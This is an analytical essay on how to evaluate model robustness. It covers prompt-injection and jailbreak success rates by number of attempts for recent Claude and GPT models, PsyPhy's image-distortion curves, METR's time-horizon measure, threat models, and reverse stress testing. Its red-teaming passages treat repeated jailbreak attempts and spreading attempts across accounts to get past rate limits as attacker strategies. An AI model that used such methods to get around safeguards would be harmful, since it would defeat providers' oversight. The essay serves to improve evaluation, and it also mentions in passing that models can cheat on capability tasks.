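Anthropic reports prompt-injection results by number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. If the attempts are independent, the rate for Opus 5 after 100 attempts would be between 2% and 13%, depending on how evenly the risk is spread across test cases. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. It also said Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

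The task can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt without those safeguards had the same 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some of the graphical tests were much harder to break than others.

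OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate resembles robust accuracy at a single budget. If each request had one attempt, ten independent attempts could succeed on anywhere from 8.5% to 59% of the requests for GPT-6 Astra. Reporting the rate at ten or 100 attempts would narrow that range considerably.

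### How far attempts resemble distance

The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, 1 − ASR@N, behaves much like a robustness curve, with N in place of the perturbation budget. It never rises as N grows, and the curves of two models can cross. The number of attempts that breaks half the requests corresponds to the median minimum distance. Evaluators of AI capabilities use a similar measure, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The number of attempts needed to break a given request varies from run to run, unlike an image's minimum distance, which is fixed for a given model, so evaluators have to average over many attempts.

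The curve for attempts also has no known endpoint. An unlimited image attack should always succeed, but an unlimited text attack may fail, either because the model is robust or because the search is poor. In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues found that even unrestricted attacks needed considerable manual effort to break models. They suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a particular hidden input. The evaluator then knows that a successful attack exists, as in the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues.

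Larger perturbations can make a success less valid, but more attempts don't. Dangerous instructions are just as dangerous if they took 10,000 attempts to obtain, so human recognition can't be used to set a cutoff for N. A justified cutoff has to be based on the attacker's resources and the provider's limits. For example, if a provider suspends accounts after 50 suspicious requests, ASR@50 describes the risk from one account, but an attacker with 20 accounts gets 1,000 attempts.

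The time and money needed to jailbreak a model can also change while the model stays the same. Cheaper computation or better tools can reduce them, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 remains the same size. Once someone publishes a working universal jailbreak, the next attacker needs only one attempt until the developer blocks it. Evaluators therefore need to report the date and the tools used with any result in hours or dollars, and repeat the test as attacks improve.

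## Whether evaluations should push a model until it fails

Once evaluators can measure the size of an attack, by distance or number of attempts, they have to decide how far to increase it. Psychologists who study perception usually continue until the subject fails. They use a method called psychophysics, in which they distort or weaken a stimulus in small, controlled steps and record how performance declines.

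### Psychophysics and the search for a threshold

Psychophysicists plot accuracy against the strength of the distortion in an item-response curve. The threshold is the point at which subjects, on average, start to fail. In a task with two possible answers, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so researchers often set the threshold where accuracy falls to 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

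RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, applied this method to image classifiers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect starting images for each class, either photographs or three-dimensional objects that a program can draw from any angle and at any size.
2. Find the model's preferred view of each class, which is the image that gets the highest score for the correct answer.
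3. Distort each preferred view in many small steps. For photographs, they used 200 steps, with most of them close to the original.
4. At each step, calculate the share of classes the model still recognises, and plot these shares as the curve.

People recognise objects best from certain angles, so a psychologist can start from one of those and expect everyone to pass the easiest trials. A network's best angle may be different, and the second step finds it. RichardWebster and colleagues argue that distorting the image from that angle then cannot raise the network's score. This is only approximately true, because the search covers a limited set of images, and a slightly sharpened copy of the best one might score higher.

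In the classification task, the model chooses among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the matching task, it receives a distorted image, the undistorted original, and an undistorted image of another class. It passes if its internal responses to the distorted image correlate more strongly with those to the original than with those to the other image.

### What PsyPhy found

RichardWebster and colleagues tested five convolutional networks (AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19), all trained on ImageNet. They varied the blur, brightness, contrast and sharpness of photographs, covered part of the picture, or added black and white specks. They also rotated and resized 40 rendered objects. The photograph tests alone used about nine million images.

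Even in the matching task, accuracy stayed high only under rotation and changes of contrast or sharpness. When the rendered objects shrank to 20% of their original size, their structure was still clearly visible, but all five networks scored about 60% or lower. With only 40 objects, the margin of error around 60% is about 15 points, so the networks may have been guessing.

Classification was much more fragile than matching. Rotations that had moderately reduced matching performance pushed classification accuracy below 20% at some angles. A test at one contrast setting would not have shown that accuracy fell quickly as contrast increased but stayed fairly stable as it decreased, until the objects had almost no contrast left.

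All five networks showed the same trends under every distortion. RichardWebster and colleagues conclude that the training data, which the networks shared, influenced their behaviour more than the architecture did. The experiment can't establish this, because it didn't vary the training data and the networks had broadly similar designs.

The curves were reasonably repeatable. The researchers ran AlexNet five times, randomly switching off half the neurons in two layers, and got curves of similar shape. But in more than half the cases, two runs differed by over 10 points somewhere along the curve, enough to move a threshold noticeably.

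The comparison with people is less complete. Twenty-four participants saw each image for a twentieth of a second, and their accuracy was roughly consistent with the networks' in only two of eleven experiments. People usually did better, but worse when contrast was reduced or brightness increased. Each participant had only five trials per experiment, all at one level of distortion. In the classification task, they chose among three classes instead of 1,000. The results show that people and networks differ at the levels tested, but not where the human threshold is.

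PsyPhy applies a fixed distortion at each step and doesn't search for the version most likely to fool the model, so its tests aren't adversarial. An attacker who combined a little blur with a slight rotation would probably make the model fail at levels where it is still accurate under either distortion alone. A robustness curve has the same form as an item-response curve, but each point shows accuracy under the worst perturbation of that size.

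### The case for testing until the model fails

A test that every model passes can't rank them. Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters that performed almost equally well, and differences appeared only when a simulated spammer began changing words.

A test that stops at the expected conditions also doesn't show how far beyond them a model keeps working. Two of the networks Durgule trained had similar robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but at 0.2 one kept most of it and the other almost none. If an attacker can make perturbations twice as large as the developer expected, only the first network still works.

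Testing at larger perturbations also reveals when a model has been tuned to the test. The network that failed at 0.2 was trained on perturbations of up to 0.1, so a test at 0.1 covered only sizes used in training. A developer who knows the largest perturbation in a test can train up to that size, which is harder when the test has no fixed limit. The developer can still tune to the type of perturbation, so testing larger sizes under the same norm only partly solves the problem.

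RichardWebster and colleagues imagine a black box that "purportedly solves visual object recognition with human-like ability" and ask how a scientist might falsify the claim. A benchmark of ordinary photographs is unlikely to make the model fail. If the scientist raises the difficulty until the model fails but people still succeed, the test can refute the claim and show under which conditions it is false.

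### A parallel from capability testing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made testing to failure its standard way of measuring what models can do. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure using 170 tasks.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

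probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success declines. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

By May 2026, METR was warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's own report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Testing a model to failure requires tasks that the strongest models usually fail, so METR needs harder tasks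 as models improve.

Tasks of similar length can differ in how hard they are for a model, just as images differ in their minimum distance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of them and failed on every run for another third. The horizon therefore summarises results across easy and hard tasks, and isn't a sharp boundary between the lengths a model can and can't handle.

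The time a task takes humans is also an uneven scale of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Perturbation size can be just as uneven. In Borji's CIFAR-10 experiment, human accuracy held steady at small sizes and then fell steeply.

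Comparisons along such a scale can be more reliable than the values themselves. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time (how long horizons take to double as new models appear) changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if all the human times were wrong by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could actually be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

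Unlike perturbed images, which are changed versions of the same input, METR's longer tasks are different tasks from its shorter ones. Also, no opponent selects them to make a particular model fail, so the time horizon, like PsyPhy's curves, describes typical performance.

### The case for staying within a stated limit

Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack should stay within the threat model that a defence's developers state. If the developers claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, finding small ℓ∞ perturbations that fool the model is important and useful research. It may show that the system has little practical value, but it doesn't break the defence, because the developers never claimed it would resist such attacks.

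They also argue that, without a threat model, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify. Anyone allowed to replace the whole picture can refute the claim "this model is robust." An attacker with no limits could even leave the image unchanged and tamper with the network's weights.

RichardWebster and colleagues use the same principle to argue for pushing models further, but they are concerned with claims of human-like recognition, for which human ability sets the limit. A claim that a defence works has no such limit until its developers state the largest perturbation size it covers. Stating this in advance also stops them from responding to a successful attack by saying they never meant to cover that size.

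Carlini and colleagues restrict only what a failure at larger perturbation sizes counts as. They still recommend increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero, to check the attack.

The time and labor required are another reason to stop early. Once perturbations are large enough that the true class may change, each image needs human labels. METR's evaluations take about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks per model. Looking for a distant failure point also leaves less time to try stronger attacks within the stated perturbation limit, where weak attacks have often hidden failures. AutoAttack produced lower scores than those published for nearly all the models that Croce and Hein tested, without using larger perturbations.

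Results at perturbation sizes far from those a buyer expects can also be misleading. In the study by Dong and colleagues, TRADES was more robust than standard adversarial training at 8/255 but less robust at nearly five times that size. A buyer who expects attacks of up to 8/255 should choose TRADES, but a score that heavily weighted the larger size could rank standard adversarial training higher.

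Testing a model until it fails shows the perturbation size at which it first fails. This size is informative, because a model that first fails at 1/255 is clearly less robust than one that first fails at 20/255. A further objection is correct that the failure alone is not informative, since every model fails eventually.

### Whether size is the right axis

Some researchers reject the choice between a small budget and a large one. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that the limit on size has made the problem artificial. Attackers have no reason to keep their changes imperceptible when they can replace a traffic sign unobserved, or when a system checks millions of faces and no person inspects each one.

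He proposes a definition without any distance. Write f for the model's answer and g for the correct label, as experts would judge it. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

A model fails when it gets an altered picture wrong even though the picture still shows the same thing. This definition covers rotation, scaling and blur as well as pixel noise. It also avoids a known problem with norms, which assign a large distance to a slight rotation that people barely notice.

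Borji intends to make the problem harder. He suspects that existing architectures can't solve it and that bounded perturbations encourage researchers to keep patching those architectures. The essay reports no experiment in which removing the bound led to a better model, so this remains a conjecture. Applying the definition would also take a lot of expert labor, because an attack tries thousands of candidates and an expert would have to label each one.

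Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to support careful work. They also consider it almost certain that a model that fails under these limits will fail under more realistic threats. Borji's position is closer to theirs than it looks, since he still plots accuracy as a curve that falls as the perturbation grows. He objects to ending the curve where changes become visible.

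Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, would test models that forecast quantities such as electricity demand by varying the scenario rather than the size of the perturbation. When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, the combination of record heating demand, frozen power plants and failed sensors caused forecasting models that had done well on ordinary test data to fail. Random noise and small adversarial changes don't resemble that sequence of events, so a model can pass both tests and still fail in a storm.

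Each of their test cases would include a description of the scenario, the procedure that creates the disturbance, the procedure's parameters and a difficulty level. The parameters must be meaningful to an expert in the field, such as a 30% rise in demand lasting two days rather than the step size of a gradient attack.

Zhao and colleagues still want graded difficulty and robustness curves, so they keep the idea of a limit but measure it in different units. Those units also involve an arbitrary choice. Difficulty has to increase with each parameter, but that requirement doesn't determine whether a 30% rise for two days is harder than a 20% rise for four. The benchmark's designer has to decide, much as someone choosing a norm decides how to weigh many small changes against one large one.

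They answer three objections:

- Larger training sets may come to include every kind of past disaster. Zhao and colleagues reply that the next one will be different, and that a correct forecast of a past disaster may only show that the model memorised it.
- Invented scenarios may be less realistic than historical records. They reply that real disasters are too rare for graded tests, and that a scenario's structure matters more than its origin.
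- Developers may train on the published parameters. They reply that evaluators can hold back some combinations of parameters for the test.

The third reply protects against memorising particular cases, but developers could still train models only on the published kinds of scenario. The proposal is a position paper with no experiments, and it covers only forecasting. PsyPhy's image distortions already meet part of the proposal, since blur and contrast are meaningful to a photographer, unlike ℓ∞ size.

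### Working back from the failure

A list of scenarios includes only the events its designers thought of. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) calls the result "tunnel vision". Financial firms address this problem with reverse stress tests, which start from a failure and search for possible causes.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the UK, requires firms to test their business plans to failure under its *Reverse Stress Testing* rule. A firm must identify circumstances that would make its plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk exceeds the firm's stated tolerance, the firm must take steps to prevent or reduce it. In its guidance, the PRA (2023) defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in the firm.

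The rule is based on the assumption that some circumstances would ruin any business. A firm must judge how likely those circumstances are, and it cannot pass by showing that its plan never fails. This is a practical answer to the objection that every model fails eventually.

*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) describes how to run a reverse stress test with market data. The tester fixes a loss, then looks for the combination of shocks that best fits both that loss and the way markets have moved together in the past. In an ordinary stress test, the tester chooses the scenario first and calculates the loss from it.

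Suppose a firm loses £1 million for each percentage point that house prices fall and the same for each point that share prices fall, and it fails once its losses reach £60 million. House prices have a standard deviation of 10 points a year and share prices 20, with a correlation of 0.5. If w lists the losses per point, Σ is the covariance matrix of the two prices and L is the fatal loss, the most likely fatal combination under a normal distribution is

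L × Σw / (wᵀΣw).

| Fatal scenario | House prices | Share prices | ℓ2 size | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | down 30% | down 30% | 42 | 1 |
| Most likely | down 17% | down 43% | 46 | about 7 |

A minimum-norm attack is also a reverse test, in which the failure is a wrong answer. It searches for the smallest change that causes the failure, so here it would select the first row. The financial test selects the second row, which is a larger change but about seven times as likely. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes reverse tests as weighing severity and plausibility together.

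An evaluator testing an image classifier could start with a specific failure, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and search for the most likely combination of fog, dirt and viewing angle that causes it. Unlike measuring perturbations with a norm, this requires an estimate of how often these conditions occur together. Estimates based on past data can also be wrong for the unusual conditions that cause failures.

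### What each purpose requires

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three reasons to measure robustness: to assess security against a real attacker, to assess worst-case reliability when nobody is attacking, and to track progress towards human-level ability. Much of the disagreement about testing to failure arises because people are measuring robustness for different reasons.

| Purpose | What should end the test | Most suitable test |
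|---|---|---|
| Security | What attackers can do | Strong attacks within those limits and somewhat beyond |
| Worst-case reliability | What could plausibly happen in use | Graded scenarios and reverse stress tests |
| Comparison with people | The point where people fail | Full curves for both the model and people |

For security, the argument for a stated threat model is persuasive, provided that its limits describe real attackers. Borji's traffic sign example shows that some attackers can make large, visible changes, which is a reason to widen the threat model in those cases rather than abandon it. The margin matters because estimates of what attackers can do are uncertain, but this uncertainty justifies testing only up to perhaps two or three times the expected perturbation size, rather than until every image fails. The objections about resources and relevance apply beyond that size.

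The argument about tests that every model passes barely applies to image defences today, since the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of the test images at a perturbation size of 8/255. It is more relevant to prompt injection, where attacks on Claude Opus 5 rarely succeeded within 15 attempts, so telling models that strong apart requires more attempts. Tests based on likelihood are poorly suited to security, because an attacker can seek out a combination that would almost never happen by chance.

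Carlini and colleagues recommend using attacks to test worst-case reliability because random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If a strong attacker can't make the system fail, unforeseen randomness probably won't either. This holds only for the kinds of change the attacker could make, so a model that withstands every change of size 8/255 may still fail in fog.

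A successful attack is weaker evidence in this setting, because the failure it finds might almost never occur by chance. A perturbation's realism therefore matters more than its size. The argument for measuring the margin is strongest here, since nobody knows how bad the worst weather will be, and it may exceed whatever the threat model assumes. It is fair to object that unrealistic perturbations are irrelevant, whether they are large or small. The objection that every model eventually fails no longer holds once the evaluator estimates how likely each failure is, as the PRA requires.

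Testing to failure is most clearly necessary when comparing a model with people, because the aim is to measure the gap between the largest perturbations each can tolerate. A test that stops at 8/255 would miss any gap that appears only at larger perturbations. The test can end once people fail too, because there is then no agreed right answer. Images that no user would ever submit are still useful here, since they can show that a model recognises objects differently from people.

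The greatest obstacle to comparing models with people is the expense of testing people at every level of distortion. Carlini and colleagues' requirement that claims be precise also applies. An experiment can refute the claim that a model tolerates as much blur as people do, but the claim that it "sees like a person" is too vague to test.

Carlini and colleagues would still disagree with Borji when developers say they want security but choose a perturbation limit because it is customary. Carlini and colleagues would have a critic judge whether the defence works within that limit, while Borji would reject the limit. The critic can do both by reporting that the defence works as claimed and that the claim is too narrow to protect anyone.

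### Why stress tests establish weaknesses better than safety

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a developer has to show that no attack can succeed. No number of failed attacks can prove this, since a single successful one would refute it.

Testing to failure doesn't remove this asymmetry. Engineers who load a steel beam until it breaks learn roughly how much similar beams can carry, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. But an image that withstands one attack at 11/255 may still fail under a better attack at 3/255. Testing until the model fails gives a definite result, but that result is only an upper bound on the model's robustness.

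PsyPhy's curves give even less assurance of safety, because nobody searched for the worst case at each step. For the same reason, they are good evidence of weakness, since no one can blame a clever attack when a network fails on an ordinary picture of a shrunken object.

In capability testing, only a success is conclusive. A model that completes a ten-hour task has shown that it can do it, unless it cheated, which METR checks for. A model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or a larger computing budget. An evaluator who makes too little effort therefore underestimates a model's capability in METR's tests and overestimates its robustness in an adversarial test. If the concern is what a capable model might do, both errors make the model look safer than it is.
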